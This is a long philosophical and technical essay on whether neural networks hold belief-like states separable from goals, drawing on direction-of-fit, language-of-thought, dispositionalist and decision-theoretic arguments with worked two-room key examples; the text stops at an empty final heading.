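# Testing Neural Networks for Separate Belief-Like States

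## What is a belief-like state, and when is it separate from other states?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the state of taking something to be true. Beliefs and desires together produce action. Someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there, and a change in either the desire or the belief can stop the trip. People now describe artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples, in the same terms. They might say that a chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday and "wants" to book a room. By reading and altering a network's internal states, researchers can investigate whether anything inside it corresponds to belief and desire, and whether the belief-like state can change while the desire-like state stays the same.

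A belief-like state is an internal state that tracks how things are and guides output as a belief would. Calling a state belief-like does not imply that the system is conscious. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly uses a category broad enough to include a thermostat, though few people would say a thermostat has a mind. The thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. These two states are separate in the sense at issue here because turning the dial changes the goal without directly changing the temperature reading.

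### Attitude, content and direction of fit

Philosophers call states such as believing, desiring, hoping and supposing propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, "Maria believes that the key is in the left room" and "Tom fears that the key is in the left room" report different attitudes toward the same proposition, which is called the content.

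Interpreting a machine requires identifying both the proposition it represents and its attitude toward that proposition. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to, so a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify the proposition. Even when the proposition is known, the attitude may not be, since a system that represents an earthquake may treat the earthquake as something that has happened or as a goal.

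Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to match the world and is true if it does, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could contain exactly the same words, but if the basket differs from the list, the shopper has made the mistake, whereas if it differs from the record, the mistake is in the record.

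Another philosopher, Michael Smith, tried to replace the picture with something closer to a test. Suppose someone looks into the left room and seems to see no key. On Smith's account, a belief that the key is there will tend to disappear, while a desire for it to be there will tend to last and to move the person to put it there. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, raise a problem for this. An experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The driver would give up that belief only if they believed the perception was accurate, so Smith's definition of belief is circular because it relies on another belief. Desires don't always fit the account either. A fair-weather fan's wish for a team to win fades as the team loses.

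These objections seem strong against Smith's account as a definition. They weaken it less as a source of evidence, since many beliefs do give way to contrary perceptions. But they mean that a state that persists despite contrary input could be a goal, or a belief in a system that discounts the input, so it helps to look at more of belief's role. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides that role into what typically causes a belief to form or change (mostly evidence), what actions it causes, and how it interacts with other states, for instance by serving as a fixed point in reasoning.

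### Two rooms and a key

Suppose that an agent must choose the left or the right room. A key lies in one of them, and the agent wants either to reach the key or to avoid it. Let k be +1 if the key is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Let g be +1 if the goal is to reach the key and −1 if the goal is to avoid it. If m stands for the correct move, with +1 for left and −1 for right, then

m = k × g.

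For example, if the key is on the left and the agent's goal is to avoid it, then m = 1 × (−1) = −1, and the agent should go right.

Two different networks could get all four cases right. Each receives a picture of the rooms and an instruction. One, the two-stage network, computes k from the picture and g from the instruction, then multiplies them. The other, the lookup network, has four internal units, one for each combination of key position (left or right) and instruction (reach or avoid). Exactly one unit switches on in each case, and each unit has its own connection to a move.

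Suppose an experimenter flips k in the two-stage network without changing the picture or g. An agent with the goal of reaching the key walks into the empty room, and an agent with the goal of avoiding it walks into the room with the key. Under either goal, the agent acts as if it had a mistaken belief about the key's location, so k is separable from g, meaning that it can change without changing the goal. The lookup network has no equivalent variable to flip. Rewiring its unit for "key left and reach" to produce a move to the right changes one case in four, and there is no more reason to call this a change of belief about the key than a change of goal.

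### What there is to look at inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple function, and passes a new list on. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing one input. A network that has just processed the sentence "the key is on the left" may carry that information in its activations, while a network whose training examples always had the key on the left may carry it in its weights. Chalmers connects this difference with an older philosophical distinction between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, and dispositional ones, like a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Occurrent attitudes would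 lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that receives "New Orleans is in" and assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again. After training a model to predict tokens, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

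Some sceptics argue that a system which only predicts words cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, but humans track the truth in some domains some of the time because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might predict text better if it internally marked sentences as true or false and used those marks in its predictions. This reply removes an argument against belief-like states in language models but, as Herrmann and Levinstein accept, gives no evidence that such states exist.

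Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum of everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added,

where h_0 is the starting list for the token. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large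 one. That leaves room for layers to write different information into different subspaces, where a subspace is a set of directions that one can read or alter as a unit.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as the key's location, from a network's activations. An intervention is a change an experimenter makes to activations or weights to see how the output changes.

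The lookup network shows why a successful reading falls short of a belief-like state. Call its four units h₁ to h₄, in the order given above. The network chooses left when

h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄

is positive. A probe that computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ recovers the key's location perfectly, giving +1 for left and −1 for right. But suppose an experimenter pushes the activations along the very pattern that the probe reads, adding some amount c to h₁ and h₂ and subtracting c from h₃ and h₄. The quantity that decides the move changes by c − c + c − c, which is zero. The location is perfectly readable, and the reading corresponds to nothing that steers the agent.

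### A separate role, a separate subspace, a separate place

Philosophers sometimes talk of a "belief box" that holds whatever a person believes. Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warn against taking the box literally, since the phrase only marks how believing something differs in function from, say, supposing it. So saying that a network has a separate belief state could mean several things, some much harder to satisfy than others.

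The least demanding version requires a distinct role. Some state must vary with the key's location and, whatever the goal, affect the agent's behavior as a belief about the key would. The goal must play a different role. This is the version that matters for the uniqueness assumption, the claim in computational theories of mind that each attitude corresponds to a computational relation that no other attitude shares. A distinct role doesn't require dedicated units, since a network could use a group of units for the key's location at one step, pass the result on, and use the same units for the goal at the next.

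A more demanding version asks for a distinct subspace or mechanism, meaning a fixed set of directions, or an identifiable chain of computation, that plays the belief role and leaves the goal to something else. Even this needn't match any individual unit. Suppose that a network has two units with activations

a₁ = k + g and a₂ = k − g.

Each unit mixes the location with the goal, so an experimenter who looked at the units one at a time would find no belief about the key. But a₁ + a₂ = 2k and a₁ − a₂ = 2g, so the location and the goal each have their own direction, at right angles to each other. The residual stream is well suited to this sort of arrangement. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so its individual entries have no special status. *Talking Heads*, a study of how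 layers pass information to one another, found a three-dimensional subspace of this kind in GPT-2, an early language model. The subspace carries information about items in a list and has nothing in particular to do with belief, but it shows that a channel can be distinct in a real model without occupying a separate region of it.

The most demanding version requires a distinct place, meaning particular units or layers that serve only belief, so that damaging them would remove beliefs but spare goals. Beliefs with a distinct place would also have a distinct subspace, because a group of units is already a set of directions. The example of a₁ and a₂ shows that beliefs can have a distinct subspace without a distinct place. Failing to find a "belief region" is therefore very weak evidence against the other two versions.

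Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in the appropriate ways, regardless of internal structure. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a related approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked language models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful summary of what these models do, but it doesn't show whether any state inside them plays the role of that number.

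### Own belief, attributed belief and "belief state"

The word "belief" has at least three meanings in neural network research, and people often quote results about one as if they were about another.

A network's own belief is what the network takes to be true. That belief could belong to the trained model, to one running conversation with it, or to a character it is playing. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, split the run into branches, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each branch. The inferred beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so the beliefs in one conversation can differ from those of the underlying model.

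An attributed belief is what the network represents someone else as believing. Suppose that in a story, Sam sees the key go into the left room and leaves, and then someone moves it to the right room. A model that follows the story has to represent both that the key is on the right and that Sam believes it is on the left. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used probes to study how models represent other people's beliefs, and found that larger size and further training both improved those representations substantially. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces a mechanism a model uses to track what a story's characters believe. A model could represent other people's beliefs very well and still produce its own outputs without a separate belief-like state, as the lookup network does.

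Engineers use "belief state" for something else again, a probability distribution over the hidden states of a system, which they update as evidence arrives. If b(i) is the current probability of hidden state i, and T(i, j) is the chance that state i turns into state j, then the updated probability of j after a new clue is proportional to

P(clue given j) × Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j).

Suppose the key is equally likely to start in either room, clues are right 80 per cent of the time, and the key changes rooms with probability 0.1 between clues. After one clue pointing left, the probability of "left" is 0.8. The chance that the key has since moved lowers it to 0.74, and a second clue pointing left raises it to about 0.92. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers and games of chance, notes that an ideal model of chess or Othello puts all the probability on the actual board, because the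 moves so far determine it. In poker, the hidden cards leave uncertainty, and the belief state summarises everything in the history of play that is relevant to what comes next.

Transformers do seem to learn belief states of this kind. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while an added signal nudged it in one of eight directions, which changed over time along a ring. A small transformer was then trained on the text without being given the signal. A probe on its residual stream identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the set-up and about 12 per cent for guessing. The figure was 52 per cent for a comparison model whose training text had the same eight nudges in no particular order, so much of the success came from recognising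 the current nudge and only a little from having learned the ring. Jerpelea also describes earlier work on artificial data with several hidden variables at once, in which the transformer kept a distribution for each variable in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

That last result looks like the separation that the key example calls for, but separate subspaces alone don't show that a network keeps its beliefs separate from its own goals. For example, a network's only task might be to predict the moves of the agent in front of the two rooms, with both the key's location and the agent's goal hidden from it. Its belief state, in the engineer's sense, would then cover both. The network might well keep the two in separate subspaces, but both would still be estimates about the world outside it, and neither would be a goal of its own.

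## Why do computational theories of mind give each attitude a role of its own?

A state that means "reach the key" could be an estimate in a network that predicts an agent's moves and a goal in the agent's own network. The difference would then have to lie in what each network does with the state. Computational theories of mind explain human attitudes in much the same way. They treat thinking as computation over mental representations, which are items in the head that have a meaning, and they treat believing and desiring as two ways of using those items.

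### One relation for each attitude

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the standard version of this view in the 1970s and 1980s. Philosophers call it the representational theory of thought. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, it is a claim about every attitude A. Each A has a psychological relation of its own, written A*, and for any person X and any proposition p,

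X As that p if and only if X bears A* to some mental representation that means that p.

On these theories, Maria believes that the key is in the left room if and only if she bears a certain relation, belief*, to a representation that means that the key is in the left room. If she only hopes it is there, she bears a different relation, hope*, to a representation with the same meaning.

Because the representation supplies the content and the relation supplies the attitude, philosophers can agree about the relation while disagreeing about meaning. Fodor thought that a representation expresses a proposition, an abstract object, while Hartry Field accepts meaningful representations without appealing to propositions. Fodor also argued that the representations form a language of thought, with words and a grammar, but the formula doesn't require this. According to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*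 (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025), defenders of a mental language now tend to treat it as a working hypothesis, and many allow for other formats alongside it. Researchers have proposed maps and vectors (lists of numbers), among other formats. The formula could therefore apply to a neural network that has no internal sentences.

Calling each relation "unique" could mean that an attitude has only one relation, or that no other attitude has the same one. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), Murat Aydede asks for both by requiring a relation that is "unique and distinct", or dedicated. He adds in a footnote, in the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, that he intends the mapping from attitudes to relations to be injective, meaning that different attitudes always map to different relations. The mapping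 from people to birthdays, for example, is not injective, because two people can share a birthday.

If belief and desire both corresponded to a single relation R, then by the formula someone would believe that p if and only if they bore R to a representation meaning that p, and they would desire that p under the same condition. Anyone who believed that their house was on fire would then want it to be. People believe things they don't want, so the formula can hold for both attitudes only if the relations differ. Nobody knows in advance whether a neural network can believe something without desiring it, so for networks the uniqueness assumption needs testing.

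### What makes a relation belief

The formula leaves belief* undefined. Stephen Schiffer's "belief box" is a placeholder for the definition, so that to believe* a representation is to have it in one's belief box. In Aydede's sketch of what the role of belief might be, perceptual systems produce beliefs, and an inferential system combines them with desires to produce further thoughts or commands to act.

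In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich gives an example of how beliefs and desires combine. Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he must get a visa to do so. We would expect him to start wanting a visa. If the representations stay the same but his attitudes to them are swapped, Sven believes that he will visit New Zealand and wants visitors to need a visa. Nothing in this second case would lead him to want a visa for himself.

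The way two states combine doesn't always show which one is the belief, though. In the two-stage network from the key example, flipping either k or g reverses the move. The belief-like state is k, because the picture of the rooms sets it, while the instruction sets g. A description of belief's role therefore has to include the state's causes as well as its effects.

Stich also imagines finding a tiny screen in someone's brain, covered with English sentences, and asks what would make those sentences the person's beliefs. If they are the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they are clearly not. It still isn't enough for them to match everything the person believes, with "there is an elephant in front of me" appearing when an elephant walks into view and vanishing when it leaves. Removing the screen might make no difference to what the person thinks or does, in which case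 the sentences would be by-products of belief. They would be much better candidates for beliefs if a device read "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" off the screen and added "Sven loves pasta". Stich suggests checking this by covering "Sven is an Italian" and seeing whether the conclusion fails to appear. In a neural network, a probe could find a match between sentences and beliefs, but covering a sentence corresponds to an intervention.

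The point of having separate boxes for belief and desire, according to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, is that the same type of representation can go in either. Suppose that a robot's memory has a slot containing "key in left room", and that a separate table marks each slot as a fact or a target. The robot's planner takes facts for granted and tries to bring targets about. If an engineer changes the mark from "fact" to "target", the robot stops assuming that the key is in the left room and starts trying to put it there. The entry hasn't moved, and its meaning is the same. (Some psychologists explain pretence similarly, as the use of ordinary representations in a role other than belief.)

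### What the assumption buys

The main benefit of giving each attitude its own role is a general explanation of action. Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. The same kind of explanation covers Sven's visa and many other cases, because it depends only on the attitudes and how their contents are related. The theory also covers new contents. Someone who has just learned what a pangolin is can immediately want to see one, doubt that there are any in Norway, or fear that they will die out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that the theory explains this by letting all the attitudes draw on one stock of representations.

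Representing facts and goals separately can also greatly reduce the number of units a neural network needs. Suppose an agent must take account of 20 yes-or-no facts and may have any one of ten goals. A lookup network with a unit for every combination would need 10 × 2²⁰ units, or about ten million. A network with one unit for each fact and each goal would need 30, plus whatever machinery combines them. This doesn't prove that a trained network will keep facts and goals apart, since it might find some other shortcut, but a lookup table quickly becomes implausible as the number of situations grows.

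The theory also offers an answer to an older puzzle about how beliefs cause behavior. If believing were a direct relation between a person and a proposition, it would be unclear how the proposition, an abstract object, could cause a person to move. On Aydede's account, the relation also involves a physical representation, which can have effects.

Not all evidence for mental representations supports the uniqueness assumption. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those asked to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. They conclude that people's beliefs about their task have an internal structure, with extra parts for the negations. That seems reasonable, but an intention to sort the non-diamonds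 and non-hearts would presumably slow people down just as much. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the form of a representation, but very little about whether belief has a relation of its own.

Generalisations that hold for beliefs whatever they are about, but not for other attitudes, would support uniqueness. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that social psychology has found some. Their best-known example is a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which people spent time on a boring task of turning knobs and then agreed to tell others that it was fun. Some received $20 for the lie and others $1. The people who received $1 later reported liking the task more. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's reading, a dollar was too little to justify lying, so the lie clashed with these people's belief that they were good, and they removed the clash by coming to believe that the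 task had been fun.

The study offers some support for the claim that beliefs change in regular ways that have little to do with evidence. It offers weaker support for a law that applies only to belief, because the experimenters measured how much people liked the task, and liking is at least as close to desire as to belief. The direct case that belief has a unique role in humans seems to rest more on how much that assumption explains than on any experiment that isolates the role.

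### Three ways for the assumption to fail

If each attitude has a relation of its own, then every attitude has a relation, it has only one, and no two attitudes have the same one. Each of these requirements can fail:

1. Two attitudes share one relation.
2. One attitude is spread over several relations.
3. No state has the role.

A network's beliefs and goals would share a state if it had a single picture of how things will turn out, set partly by what it sees and partly by its instructions, and acted to make that picture come true. Changing the picture would change both what the network expected and what it aimed at, so an experimenter could not give it a false belief about the key without also giving it a different goal.

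If a robot had one state that recorded the key's location for steering and another that recorded it for answering questions, an attitude would be spread over several relations. An experimenter could then make the robot walk to the right while it still reported that the key was on the left. Aydede expects something similar in people. The everyday notion of belief covers a current thought, a memory from years ago, a proposition the person has never considered but would accept at once, and every degree of confidence. He thinks a single scientific construct is unlikely to match all of these.

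The uniqueness assumption has content only if psychologists need an independent reason to treat relations as one, for example that the same inputs change them and they combine with desires according to the same rules. Without that requirement, if R₁ and R₂ each played part of the role of belief, a defender of uniqueness could define belief* as the relation "R₁ or R₂" and count only one relation. The same kind of definition would also merge belief with desire.

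The lookup network lacks this role, since it has no equivalent of k to flip. In *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), Stich takes seriously the possibility that people lack it too. Everyday psychology might be as wrong about the mind as folk medicine has been about the body, and beliefs might not exist. Lacking the role is different from violating propositional modularity, the claim that individual beliefs are discrete. A network could use one large state as its belief about everything, separate from its goals, even if no part of that state was the belief about the key.

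### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett raised an objection in a 1977 review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program represented that it should do this. The habit emerged from the rest of its computations. Dennett saw no reason to expect human beliefs to be more directly related to what goes on inside the head.

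The reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, distinguishes representations from the rules for using them. The program explicitly represents positions on the board. It follows rules in moving from one position to another, but it needn't represent those rules, just as people draw logical inferences without consulting a logic textbook in their heads. The program never looks up a rule about queens, so the theory doesn't predict that the program represents one.

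Fodor treats beliefs that nobody has thought about in a related way. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but it is hard to accept that they had a mental representation of this before anyone mentioned it. He restricts the theory to core cases, in which the attitude is an actual cause in some mental process, and sums this up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The belief about elephants causes nothing until the question comes up, so it needs no representation before then.

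I would expect many readers to find this a little convenient.

Whenever researchers fail to find a representation, a defender can say that the case wasn't a core one. Restricting the theory to core cases is meaningful only if there is an independent way to tell whether an attitude is a cause. One sign would be whether it has effects beyond a single habit. A player who really believed that queens should come out early would recommend it to beginners, expect opponents to do it, and reconsider after reading a book that advised against it. Dennett's program does none of this, so excluding it is fair. The objection still shows that a description of what a system "thinks" can be useful even when the system contains nothing matching it that could be read or altered as a unit.

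### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists pose a more radical challenge, since they define belief without reference to internal structure. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) describes someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. This person tends to go to the fridge when they want a beer, would be surprised to find none, and is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel then imagines an alien, Alpha-1, with all these dispositions and completely unknown internal workings. He argues that we should count Alpha-1 as believing there is beer in the fridge, whatever we might later discover about those workings.

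Schwitzgebel also objects, on more empirical grounds, that stored sentences like "there's beer in the fridge" probably oversimplify something far more complicated, which he compares to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, divides the difficulty into three problems. First, someone who goes to get a beer might have representations of beer in the fridge, of Lucky Lager in the fridge and of Dan's favourite beer in the kitchen, and it is unclear which of them caused the trip. Second, it is unclear which of these near-duplicates the person has stored. Third, some beliefs fade gradually, as when someone slowly loses the ability to recall an acquaintance's name, whereas a representation would seem to be either there or not.

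Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments could answer several of these questions. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets can work out that there are fewer than 127, but the inference should take longer than retrieving the stored belief, other things being equal. Both authors accept that other things often aren't equal, since retrieving an old password can be slow. As for the forgotten name, a representation can remain in storage while becoming harder to reach, which is why people can often recognise a name they can't recall.

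They also argue that dispositions alone can't cause behaviour. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, a disposition to go to the fridge needs some mental event to set it off, and they think the best candidate is the activation of a representation. This argument establishes less than they want. Every move the lookup network makes has a cause that can be identified exactly, but none of these causes is a belief about the key. The argument also needs evidence that the causes are organised as the theory says, with one state serving many goals.

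The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Schwitzgebel accepts that a stored representation might explain someone's dispositions, and denies only that having the representation is what makes the person a believer. In a 2016 post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he imagined scientists finding the architectural structure that people have if they believe that their daughter is at school, and wrote, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." By 2022 he said only that such a discovery would weaken his argument but perhaps not destroy it. Either way, a dispositionalist can investigate whether a network has separate internal states for facts and goals without agreeing to call one of those states a belief.

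### Many stores, one role

People often hold inconsistent beliefs, which might seem to challenge the idea that belief has a single role. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that human beliefs are divided among many stores, called fragments. Each fragment is internally consistent, but one can contain p while another contains not-p, and the situation determines which one a person uses. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reject the "web of belief" view, in which everything a person believes forms a single connected network that adjusts as a whole.

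One of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert about a fictional warehouse fire. Participants read 13 messages, one at a time. The fifth mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. Asked why the fire had spread so quickly, one wrote that oil fires are hard to put out. Yet over 90 per cent recalled the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both the original message and the correction, and that different questions activated different fragments.

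They find further support in people's guesses about things they don't know, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. The average of two guesses by the same person tends to be more accurate than either guess, particularly if the guesses are three weeks apart. This would make sense if the person drew on different fragments, with different errors, for each guess. But a person who sampled at random from one large store would also make partly independent errors, so this result is weaker evidence for fragments than the warehouse fire is.

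Even there, the participants might have had a single store and searched it badly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say in a footnote that they have no idea how to tell poor searching from divided storage, and they count anything with a separate pattern of access as a separate database. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the term "fragment", as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological.

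If fragments exist, they don't automatically violate the uniqueness assumption. Two fragments can both contain beliefs, just as two filing cabinets can both contain customer records, so long as the contents of both respond to evidence, feed into inference and combine with desires in the same way. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can therefore say that beliefs in different stores all play the same role.

Some cases that fragmentation is supposed to explain challenge this answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a person who sincerely says that the races are equal but crosses the street to avoid someone of another race. They attribute an egalitarian belief to one fragment, which guides speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief to another, which guides low-level behaviour. If the person could draw on either fragment for speech under the right conditions, both plausibly play the same role and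 differ only in when they are active. But if the second fragment could never affect speech or planning, the two states play different roles, and it would be more accurate to say that belief is spread over several relations.

Redundant storage also makes it harder to find belief-like states in a network. Suppose a network stores the key's location twice, and either copy is enough to guide its moves. An experimenter who alters one copy may see no change in behaviour and conclude that the network has no belief-like state about the key, even though it has two.

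## Why can behaviour alone not separate beliefs from desires?

Inferring what an agent believes from what it does relies on an assumption about what it wants, and a different assumption could lead to a different conclusion about its beliefs. This applies even to the inferences people make about each other all the time. Without this problem, watching behaviour would be a convenient alternative to altering a network's internal states, which is difficult and can mislead.

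### Two agents that choose alike

Decision theorists usually describe choices under uncertainty in terms of expected utility. The agent assigns a probability P(s) to each possible state of the world s, and a number, called a utility, to each outcome according to how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the utility of the result if the agent does a and the state is s. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities represent its beliefs and the utilities represent its desires.

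Suppose an agent wants to reach the key and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is in the left room. Finding the key is worth 1 in either room, and missing it is worth 0. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and going right has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

A second agent has no idea where the key is, so P(left) = 0.5. But it values finding the key in the left room at 1.6 and in the right room at only 0.4. Going left therefore has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, and going right has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This agent goes left like the first one, but because of its desires rather than its beliefs.

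Changing the size of the prizes doesn't distinguish the two agents. If an experimenter makes the prize in the right room three times as valuable, going right scores 0.6 for both agents, and both still go left. If the prize is five times as valuable, going right scores 1 for both, and both go right.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general argument. Take any agent with probabilities P and utilities u, and any other probabilities Q, where neither P nor Q rules out any state. For each state s and outcome x, define a new utility

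vₛ(x) = (P(s) / Q(s)) × u(x).

Then Q(s) × vₛ(x) = P(s) × u(x) in every state, so every action has the same expected utility under both descriptions. In the key example, the ratio P/Q is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on the left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 on the right. Choices fix only the product of probability and utility, which can be divided between belief and desire in infinitely many ways if the value of an outcome may depend on the state.

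This can happen without any strange preferences. Baccelli mentions a case involving exchange rates, roughly like this one. Suppose a pound will buy one dollar if candidate A wins an election and two dollars if candidate B wins. A trader is indifferent between receiving a pound if A wins and receiving a pound if B wins. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to the trader either way will conclude that the trader thinks the candidates are equally likely to win. At these exchange rates, the trader is also indifferent between receiving one dollar if A wins and two dollars if B wins. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the trader either way will conclude that the trader thinks A is twice as likely to win as B.

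### What Savage's theorem assumes

People often cite a 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage as proof that choices reveal beliefs. Savage set out conditions for rational preferences and showed that an agent whose preferences meet them chooses as if maximising expected utility. The theorem yields exactly one set of probabilities, and utilities that are fixed except for their unit and zero point, like a temperature scale.

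The probabilities are unique only if utility is state-independent, meaning that finding the key is worth the same to the agent in either room. The two agents make the same choices, so both meet Savage's conditions equally well, and no choice could show that the assumption is true. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption a convention.

The assumption is often false of ordinary outcomes, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Treating "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in the sun" as different outcomes would avoid this problem but create another, because Savage's proof requires preferences over constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state. Constant acts are already odd in Savage's own example, where a cook decides whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette. One such act would produce a good six-egg omelette even if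 the sixth egg was rotten. If the umbrella outcomes were split, the agent would need preferences about an act that produces "an umbrella in the rain" even on a sunny day.

Choosing an artificial network's rewards does not guarantee state-independence. A network that earned a reward of 1 for finding the key in either room might still value one room more than the other. If the key was usually on the left during training, the network might have learned either to expect it there or to prefer going left.

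### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far, both agents have at least chosen well given their beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by its policy π, the full rule for what it does in every situation. A reward function R gives the agent's desires, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that

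p(R) = π.

The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows the policy perfectly and ask whether the observer can recover p and R. In general the observer can't, because for any reward function at all there is a planner that produces the same policy. An agent that always walks to the key might fit any of these descriptions:

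- It wants the key and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the key and always picks the worst move for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- It wants to make exactly the move it makes in each situation, and takes whatever pays most at once.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not single out the sensible agent, even though the last three explanations seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running a planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed routine is nearly that simple, because it is the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. The agent that wants the opposite of what it gets is about as simple as the sensible agent, because its description needs only two extra minus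 signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner.

A sensible description of a human being probably needs a longer program. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include the strength of the effect in each case. It would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. This part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture, and their results about the simpler pairs assume a reasonable programming language. But even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to tell wanting the key from wanting to avoid it.

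Humans seem able to separate beliefs from desires when they watch other people, and they often agree about what those people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. In a blog post, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder similarly sees no way to attribute beliefs without some standard of how a rational agent ought to behave, since sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal states, which gives them evidence beyond its policy, but they then need criteria for which of those states count as beliefs.

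### Changing the task and the odds

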